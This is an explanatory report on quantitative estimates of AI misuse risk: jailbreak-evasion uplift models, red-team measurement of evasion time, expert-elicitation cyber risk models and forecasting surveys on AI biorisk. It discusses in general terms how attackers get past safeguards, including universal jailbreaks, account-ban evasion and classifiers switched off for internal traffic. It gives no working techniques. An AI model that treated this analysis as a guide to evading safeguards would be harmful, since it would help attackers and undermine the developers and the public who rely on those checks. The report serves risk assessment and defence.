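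- *E(r)*, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests

Experts on the threat estimate the first four, using tests of dangerous capabilities for *p_pre* and *Q*. *E* comes from a red team's results.

Expected harm is then attempts times damage times the average chance of success. The average weights each amount of time by the share of actors who invest it:

harm without the model = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

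harm with the safeguarded model = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

uplift = harm with the safeguarded model − harm without the model

Uplift here is measured in expected harm per year. The paper's second equation, which gives the harm without the model, has a misprint, showing *p_pre* where the text requires *p_none*. Anyone who copied it would subtract the harm from an unguarded model and get a negative uplift, which would wrongly imply that releasing the safeguarded model reduces harm.

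Nobody can measure *p_post*, the chance of success with the safeguarded model, directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the unguarded curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs time *r/Q* to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E(r)* to that time, but they don't change his chance of success once he has the same answers. For example, an attacker who would make three requests per working day would make 60 in a month of 20 working days. If getting past the safeguards 60 times takes him another month, his chance of success after two months is the same as it would have been after one month without them.

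### Measuring the evasion curve

To estimate *E*, experts write a list of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Each red teamer then tries to get answers, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). Plotting requests answered against hours spent gives one curve per red teamer. The developer extends these curves beyond the end of the test and combines them into a distribution.

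Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from account bans separately, because a red teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become erratic. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals instead of banning them. A second red team works out how much time to add for each ban by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts adjust its result for illegal methods that the team can't try, such as using stolen documents. The developer needs to make this measurement only once for a given set of identity checks. If a red teamer spent 40 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost five accounts, and a new account takes six hours to get, the total is 70 hours.

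The timing of patches also needs adjusting for the test. In the example, the developer retrains its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests before the next retraining, but experts in the example think a novice can use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

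### A worked example

All the figures in this example are made up. Novices make ten attempts a year. Most give up after a month, but a few carry on for a year. The safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so the last column gives the chance of success without safeguards at half the time invested. That chance is zero at half a month and 0.4% at three months.

| Time invested | Share of actors | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
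|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.0075 | 0.057 | 0.015 |

The unguarded total, for example, is 10 × (70% × 0.1% + 25% × 1% + 5% × 5%) = 0.057. The unguarded model adds 0.0495 expected successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.0075, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the uplift. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected damage added by the model falls from $49.5 million a year to $7.5 million.

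Actors who invest a year make 5% of the attempts but account for 44% of the successes with an unguarded model. If they made up 10% of actors and the one-month group 65%, the unguarded total would rise from 0.057 to 0.082. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many actors would persist for a year, but there is little evidence on this because such actors are rare.

The equations also need a correction when safeguards are strong. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time needed, and the unguarded curve were linear between the given points, the expected number of successes would be 0.0064, which is lower than without any AI. This is impossible because an attacker can always ignore the model. The evaluator should therefore use *p_none* wherever it is higher than *p_post*. This raises the total to 0.0094, which means the model still adds a little risk.

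Averaging the red team's curves into one would cause a larger error. Suppose safeguards triple the time an attack takes for half of the attackers and don't slow the other half. On average they double it, as before. But the expected number of successes is 0.034, and the safeguards remove only 46% of the uplift instead of 85%, because the attackers who aren't slowed contribute most of the harm. This is a good reason to keep the whole distribution of *E*, as Clymer and colleagues do.

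### Ten hours of searching and months of work

In the example, the safeguards add time to every request. At three requests per eight-hour day, they would have to add 2 hours 40 minutes to each request to double the total time. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends time only once, to find it, and *E(r)* then stays the same however many requests he makes.

Suppose the attacker takes ten hours to find a way around the safeguards, and it keeps working. At about 160 working hours a month, the attacker loses a sixteenth of a month. The expected number of successes falls from 0.057 to 0.0556, so the safeguards remove about 3% of the uplift. A one-off search would have to take about 700 hours to remove as much uplift as the doubling does.

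This is central to a dispute over how much jailbreak resistance achieves. Critics argue that if people can break every model with around ten hours of work, safeguards barely inconvenience anyone serious about building a biological weapon, since the rest of the project takes months. If their premise is right, the uplift model supports their conclusion, because even a one-off search that takes 40 hours removes only 11% of the uplift.

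Defenders of safeguards mostly dispute the premise. One reply is that a search takes many suspicious queries, which makes the attacker easier to catch. If he lost five accounts and needed 20 hours to replace each, the one-off effort would rise from ten hours to 110, and the safeguards would remove about a quarter of the uplift, a substantial improvement but far from 85%. Monitoring would achieve much more if it led to an arrest, but the model has no term for arrests.

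Another reply is that a novice may lose weeks on a wrong answer that he can't recognize. *E(r)* should include those weeks for each wrong answer. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues considered penalizing red teamers for wrong submissions, but in their main design red teamers learn the score of each submission and can try again without penalty. The design therefore probably understates how long a novice would need. This reply is weaker for recent models, because the best jailbreaks of them reduce accuracy only slightly.

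People also disagree about which searches to count. If it takes ten hours to elicit an answer about chemical weapons, that is weak evidence of how long an answer about biological weapons would take when the developer has put its strongest classifiers only on biology. But an attacker who needs answers only to his own questions may get them sooner than a red team that has to cover a whole domain.

The most important question, though, is how long a jailbreak lasts. If the developer keeps blocking jailbreaks, the attacker has to keep finding new ones, and a one-off cost becomes a recurring one:

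slowdown = 1 + (hours to find a jailbreak ÷ working hours for which it lasts)

The next table applies this to the same invented actors, with ten hours for each search.

| How long each jailbreak lasts | Slowdown | Expected successes per year | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 2.25 times | 0.014 | 87% |
| One working week | 1.25 times | 0.040 | 34% |
| One month | 1.06 times | 0.052 | 10% |
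| Whole project | 10 hours in total | 0.056 | 3% |

A ten-hour jailbreak can thus be a serious obstacle or almost none, depending on how quickly the developer finds out and responds. The top row is optimistic because the developer would have to notice a private jailbreak on the day someone starts using it, and the attacker would have to need the model again the next day.

### Whether attackers need help for months

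In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it expects non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore gives priority to universal jailbreaks that preserve the model's capabilities over methods that work briefly or give poor answers. Anthropic had forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its bounty programme and outside red teams found.

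Suppose such jailbreaks worked on one day in ten. The safeguards would then make an attacker take about ten times as long to collect his answers if he could use only three a day and had to see the results before asking more questions. But an attacker who knew all 60 of his questions in advance could ask them on the first day a jailbreak worked, and would lose only the time he spent waiting for that day.

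Anthropic acknowledges that someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees that sustained help probably raises risk more than a single conversation. But he thinks one conversation could still make a substantial difference, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few points.

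His objection is strongest for people who already have most of the skills they need. A novice in a laboratory will run into unforeseen problems and have to come back with new questions. A trained biologist who lacks one technique may need only one good answer, and getting it takes *E(1)*, which could be a few hours even if *E(60)* is a month. The uplift model covers only novices, so its results don't apply to the biologist.

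### The model's six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

The first assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, the minimum time that counts as an attempt. This is reasonable for growing and spreading a pathogen, but it would leave out someone who used a model to break into a computer system over a weekend.

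The number of attempts is also fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year. If the safeguarded model in the example attracted enough new attackers to raise the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the expected successes would rise from 0.015 to 0.0225 and the uplift would double, even though each attacker's chance of success stayed the same. A developer could allow for this by using a higher *a* for the world with the model than for the world without it.

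In the risk model, each attempt is independent of the others. Calculating the expected number of successes doesn't require independence, because expected values add even when events are linked. But links matter if one attacker's discoveries help the next, because that raises the success curve. They also affect how bad the worst year could be, since a shared jailbreak could lead to several successes close together.

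The fourth assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. That leaves out money, the chance of arrest and the severity of the attack. A model that helped attackers choose a more dangerous pathogen would raise *D*, but the equations use the same *D* with and without the model. The assumption also equates an hour of jailbreaking with an hour of laboratory work. Some novices would find jailbreaking easier, and others who would have spent months on the project itself might give up when the model keeps refusing.

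Attackers are also assumed to make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. A sensible attacker would instead take the blocked questions to another model or a library and use the safeguarded model for the rest, which would make the delay shorter than *E(r)*. Letting red teamers choose the easiest requests first offsets some of this error, because a real project also has to cover the hard steps.

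The final assumption is that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. This assumption justifies patching each jailbreak after three answers in the test. If it is false, the patching rule makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because a real attacker could get 60 answers from one jailbreak before the daily update, while the red teamer had to find a new jailbreak after every three. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests at an upper limit for the whole project. For an attacker who can plan ahead, that limit could be far above three a day.

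### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, to find out how long a developer would have to respond. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and from a chosen date onward the model behaves as if it had no safeguards.

After a jailbreak, attackers who are already partway through keep their progress. The simulation finds the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success and continues from there. In the invented example, an attacker who has spent three months with the safeguarded model has a 0.175% chance of success, the same as after 1.5 months without safeguards. Three more months of full help bring him to the 4.5-month point on the unguarded curve, where his chance is 0.7%, compared with 0.4% if the safeguards had held. The published pseudo-code mistakenly adds the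 earlier 0.175% to the 0.7%, which already includes it, and so would overstate the risk after the jailbreak.

With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. The developer promises to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a month is short enough in this case, though they call the figure arbitrary. A developer with different attackers or a more capable model would have to run its own simulation.

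Applying the same method to the invented actors shows how much the results depend on the limit. The table gives the expected number of successes per year, based on the rate reached some time after the jailbreak appears.

| Time since the jailbreak | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| Just before | 0.015 |
| 1 month | 0.026 |
| 3 months | 0.035 |
| 6 months | 0.047 |
| 12 months | 0.057 |

If the developer's limit is 0.03, it has just under two months to respond. If the limit is 0.02, it has about two weeks, so a one-month response is too slow. Both limits would have allowed the release, when the estimate was 0.015. A developer that wants a month to respond has to keep its normal risk well below its limit.

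The risk rises gradually because most successes in the example come from long projects, and an attacker who is about to finish has little time left to benefit from the jailbreak. Several things could make it rise faster. The simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't bring in more attackers, which is doubtful, since most attackers would hear about the jailbreak through publicity. An attacker who expected a jailbreak could prepare questions in advance and save the answers, and would still have them after the developer restricted access. A developer also can't start its one-month response to a private jailbreak until it learns of it.

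### Harms that need only a few answers

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can lead to serious harm. In the ferry case, for example, if the attack needs four good answers and each takes 2 hours 40 minutes of evasion, the safeguards add less than 11 hours. The extortion gang is willing to spend two working days evading them, so it gets everything it needs. In the biological example, where an attacker made 60 requests a month, the same delay per request removed 85% of the uplift.

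If an attacker can finish an attack within days of finding a jailbreak, a developer that needs a month to react can't stop it and can only limit the number of later attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

A list of harmful requests may also miss the one an attacker chooses, because there are many ways to achieve the same result, as in an attack on a company's network. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If users can't get the model to do those, they probably can't get it to do the others. This method is hard to apply in cybersecurity, because defenders make the requests closest to legitimate work every day, and a developer that blocked them all would lose many honest customers.

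For these harms, reducing the damage may be more effective than raising the evasion cost. The AI Security Institute mentions hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as one alternative. In the uplift model, such measures lower *D* or the success curves but don't change *E*. If the ferry company could restore its bookings from a backup within an hour, an attack would do little damage even if the model had answered all of the attacker's questions.

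### From an estimate to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above a set limit. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise that risk above the limit only by helping novices along one known route, which experts judge from capability tests.
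- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will in fact stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The uplift model and the simulation support the second claim. The developer tests before release and doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is over the limit. After release, it keeps testing with a red team that can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker would. If the risk forecast for the coming month approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

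Much of the evidence consists of arguments that the test was hard enough. Red teamers should have more skill than novices and at least as many resources. They should earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer a test that allows the release. The developer hides the list of requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that they can't prepare for those specific requests.

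The claim that the safeguards will stay in place gets the least support. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and the lack of any likely outsider with the motive and ability to remove the safeguards. They don't discuss mistakes inside the company, which have since turned out to matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Mowshowitz says that roughly 50,000 people were involved and that the cause was a label marking the traffic as internal. The failure lasted about eleven months, while the safety case allows one month for a correction.

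Nothing suggests that a contractor used this access to work on a weapon, and the contractors were people doing paid work, not a random sample of attackers. But the evasion cost was zero for anyone with this access, and a red team that attacks the ordinary product can't discover that. The same applies to stolen access keys and to customers whom a developer has exempted from its classifiers. In the invented example, if 10% of attackers had such access, the expected successes would rise from 0.015 to 0.019 and the uplift would rise by more than half. If a developer could estimate the share of attackers with such access, it could include these routes by setting *E* to zero for that share.

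### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a calculation like this for a real model. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February report comes closest to the uplift model, because it covers how long a project takes, how many queries it needs, how often jailbreaks work and where else someone could get help. But Anthropic does not combine these into a number, and instead rates its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

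Anthropic says test results are hard to translate into risk because it is unsure how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. In its two-day trial of planning for a biological weapon, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for people without the model, but every plan had critical failures. An evaluator would need a further argument to get from these scores to *p_pre* at six months, the chance that a half-year project succeeds.

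Anthropic's August report gives probabilities, but for a different threat, in which well-resourced groups develop new weapons. As Mowshowitz reports them, the chance that a given group makes an attempt is 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon is 5% to 20% per decade. Their product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would fit ten such groups.

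That chain doesn't include evasion cost, so better safeguards would leave all three probabilities unchanged unless someone adjusted the chance of success by hand. Mowshowitz also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI model helps. The uplift model makes both connections explicit, but it requires two success curves and a distribution of patience that nobody has measured.

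## Adding expert judgement about actors, attempts and damage

No test of an AI model shows how many people will try to misuse it, how long they will persist or how much damage a successful attempt would do. Evaluators take these numbers from crime statistics and past cases, and ask experts where those records are lacking.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step way to combine such judgements with test results. In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers come mainly from the research organisation SaferAI. They split the number of attempts in two:

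expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The split separates two effects of AI, which can draw in new criminals and can also let existing ones attack more often.

### Scenarios and a baseline without AI

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become worse with AI. Each scenario also fixes the attackers' resources. For example, the group in the ransomware scenario has about ten members and $1 million. The scenario therefore mostly defines how persistent the attackers are, so the researchers don't have to estimate the distribution of patience that the uplift model requires.

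Next, the researchers divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed list can leave out routes an expert would consider when judging the attack as a whole.

The third step is a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. In the ransomware scenario, the targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attack has eleven steps. The researchers treat two as certain to succeed and give the other nine chances of 50% to 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. They assume ten groups that each attack 200 times a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is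 $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Few of these estimates come from direct counts, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether the numbers made sense together. By their estimates, each group collects $2.1 million in ransom a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is believable for this kind of crime. If all ransomware criminals earned about as much, the total would be roughly $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

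Experts reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one person and deliberate errors.

### Asking experts what a test score means

The fourth step is to choose how to measure what an AI can do for the attackers. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty, selected five, and paired each factor in the risk model with one of the benchmarks.

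In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for each of the five tasks. They are asked, roughly, how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of the attack if they had full access to an AI and the task was the hardest one that AI could reliably do. They also answer similar questions about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage.

The questioning follows the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies within the range. Asking for all four reduces overconfidence. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), and then answer alone again, with the second answers replacing the first.

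Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round (five tasks for each of ten factors), so the group covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

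The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

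Some experts also seemed unaware of how unusual their views were. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wide range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could do a harder task, even though the instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. The results for the other eight scenarios are therefore much weaker evidence.

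### Combining the answers by simulation

The last step combines the estimates into a total. Multiplying the best guesses would usually give too low an average, because experts tend to report the most likely value, and the plausible values often extend much further above it than below. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

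If the number of groups is at least 4, most likely 12 and at most 60, the average is about 19. Probabilities are modelled with a Beta distribution.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* then carries the uncertainty in every factor through to the total. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of yearly damage. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing experts within a run would let high and low estimates partly cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

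This way of pooling gives every expert equal weight, so one extreme answer can shift the average a lot. If eight experts put a risk at 0.1% and a ninth puts it at 10%, the average is 1.2% but the median is still 0.1%. The median protects against one person's mistake, but it also ignores the ninth expert if only that expert has understood the danger.

The table gives results for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts. Each cell has the most likely value, followed by a range with a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one.

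| | With the best AI of late 2025 | With an AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average. When the researchers compared averages, they found that AI increased the risk in this scenario. The human experts expected a far larger increase than the simulated experts did.

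By the same comparison, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical uncertainty ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The decrease may therefore come more from the shape of the AI model's uncertainty ranges than from any effect of AI on espionage.

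### Which factor causes the increase

A developer or defender may also want to know how much of an increase in damage comes from each factor. The dollar amounts depend on the order in which one changes the factors. Suppose baseline damage is $4 million a year, and an AI doubles both the number of attacks and their chance of success. Whichever factor changes first adds $4 million, and the second adds $8 million. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

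Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order, and the calculation becomes

factor's share = ln(factor with AI ÷ factor without AI) ÷ sum of the sizes of all these logarithms

Suppose AI raises the number of actors by 50%, the attempts per actor by 20%, the chance of success by 100% and the damage by 10%. The risk then rises almost fourfold. The chance of success accounts for 50% of the increase, the number of actors for 29%, attempts for 13% and damage for 7%. A factor that fell would have a negative share.

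No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per actor never contributed the most, because the simulated experts thought attackers would lack the infrastructure for many more attacks or would fear the police. The shares describe only the experts' estimates, so if the experts are wrong about how many criminals AI will attract, the shares will be wrong too.

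### Adding safeguards to the calculation

All nine risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. The researchers left out safeguards because attackers could still jailbreak leading models, but they suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets access. This probability is close to *g* in the formula for the ferry case, and like *g*, it should multiply only the increase over the baseline, because attackers without access can still use their old methods.

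### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

Engineers call this kind of calculation *probabilistic risk assessment*. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a failure and follows what might happen next. Regulators can then set a numerical limit. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

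Estimates of AI misuse are based on much less data than estimates of nuclear or aviation risk, where engineers can test many components and record how often they fail. Attackers also respond to defences. If a company protects one part of its network, attackers will try another, so a failure rate measured last year may no longer apply.

Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2025 that requires less precision. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors multiply the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in a broad band of likelihood rather than give an exact probability. Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they are too wide for some purposes. For example, if a developer halved *g*, its estimate might stay in the same band.

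### Forecasting the outcome directly

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly, without estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under different assumptions about AI. These are the experts' median answers.

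| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

Taken literally, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The measures in the last row would remove about 90% of the increase from AI. They combine closed weights and protection against jailbreaks with a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, so the 90% isn't an estimate of what jailbreak safeguards achieve alone.

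Most of the forecasters expected no AI model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. The experts' own answers imply that their estimate should then have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A later survey did not show that increase. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had different members, but either the first overestimated how much the virology result would matter, or the second hadn't fully taken it into account.

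The second panel's answers also varied widely. A quarter were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so even an accurate answer would overstate the risk from misuse alone.

This panel overestimated how well novices with AI models would do in the trial. The median forecast was that 27% would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists forecast 40% and superforecasters 16%, so knowing the subject did not make people more accurate here. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and still overestimate how much it helps people in a laboratory.

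### One broad question or many narrow ones

People who favour direct forecasts argue that a good expert can account for things a fixed formula leaves out. For example, if ransomware becomes more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and companies that lose money will improve their defences. The cyber models don't include this response by defenders, but an expert making a direct forecast can account for it without writing an equation.

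Supporters of narrow questions reply that experts answering a broad one may have different events in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. With narrow questions, the organisers can see which step the experts disagree about. But if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the problem is in how the organisers connected the steps, and nobody can see that from the simulation's results.

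Using both methods can help expose such problems. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model that converts capability test results into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were similar to the author's, though everyone was very uncertain. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had made their estimates before seeing the model, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

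### How well the estimates can be checked

Some of these estimates are almost impossible to test against events. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that none will happen in ten years. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be very little help in telling which figure was right.

Cybercrime is common enough to allow better checks on a risk model. If the model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, something in the model is probably wrong. But AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at once, so a rise in damage would be hard to attribute to a particular AI. Murray and colleagues suggested publishing predictions before trials that measure uplift, which would give quicker and clearer feedback, but they had not yet done so.

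The benchmarks are also weak measures of how much a model would help with a real attack. Neither tests the ability to manipulate people, which is central to several of the scenarios. The experts had to judge an AI's help with ransom negotiations partly by its ability to solve cryptography puzzles. If testers elicit a model's capabilities poorly, its benchmark scores will be too low and every scenario that uses them will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect this source of error would outweigh all the others if they included it.

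The models treat the main factors as independent, although an attack that becomes easier will probably attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful to attackers or nearly useless, and each group makes 100 attacks either way. If AI is useful, 20 groups attack and 10% of attacks succeed, for 200 successes. If it is nearly useless, five groups attack and 2% succeed, for ten. The average is 105 successes, but multiplying the average number of groups (12.5) by 100 attacks and the average success rate (6%) gives only 75. Drawing all of a run's values from one expert captures some of this connection, but misses the part that comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

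The steps within an attack are less of a problem, because the experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. The experts estimate average damage, and a few enormous attacks could account for much of that average even if no one has ever seen one.

The results can also look far more exact than they are. Murray and colleagues report the most likely damage in the ransomware scenario to a hundredth of a cent, although the top of the range is 200 times the bottom. They advise against basing decisions on these numbers yet, but someone who copies the total into a summary may leave out the range and the warning.

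The main defence of explicit guesses is that other people can inspect and correct them. It is hard to show that a developer is wrong when it says that its AI "significantly" helps attackers. But if it says that ten groups make 200 attacks each, a police analyst can point out that there are 40 groups, and anyone can recalculate the total. Nuclear safety developed in a similar way. Critics attacked the first big American study of reactor risk, published in 1975, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in early 1979. But the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

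This is a good reason to publish such models, including the experts' reasoning and ranges, but a weaker reason to rely on the totals now, because reactor engineers had years of operating records to correct their first estimates.

### Ten times the attempts, half the jailbreaks

Uncertainty about the number of attempts can easily outweigh an improvement in safeguards. In the ferry case, the harm due to the model is

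attempts per year × g × (c − b) × damage per success

Suppose that full help from the model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points, and that each success causes $2 million in damage. The developer improves its safeguards so that a quarter of attackers get past them instead of half, but experts can only narrow the number of attempts to between 60 and 600 a year.

| Attempts per year | Harm if half get past the safeguards | Harm if a quarter do |
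|---|---|---|
| 60 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| 600 | $24 million | $12 million |

The better safeguards halve the harm in each row, but harm differs tenfold between the rows. If the developer has promised to keep harm below $6 million a year, it can't tell whether either version stays below that limit. If the number of attempts is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 600 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding the limit is 60% with the old safeguards and 30% with the new ones.

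The uncertainty could reverse a comparison of the two versions. If a different team assessed each version, and each team picked its own number of attempts at random from that range, the version with better safeguards would have a 24% chance of getting the higher estimate of harm.

A single team avoids this problem if it uses the same number of attempts for both versions. Whether there are 60 attempts or 600, the new safeguards halve the harm due to the model, provided that both versions attract the same attackers. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the new version is safer than the old one, even if it has little idea whether the new version is safe enough.

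## Severity ratings and decisions

A developer must decide how to respond to a reported jailbreak even if it can't estimate harm to within a factor of ten. It may have only days, too little time for expert panels and simulations. The US government faced such a decision over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when developers and officials had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

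Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

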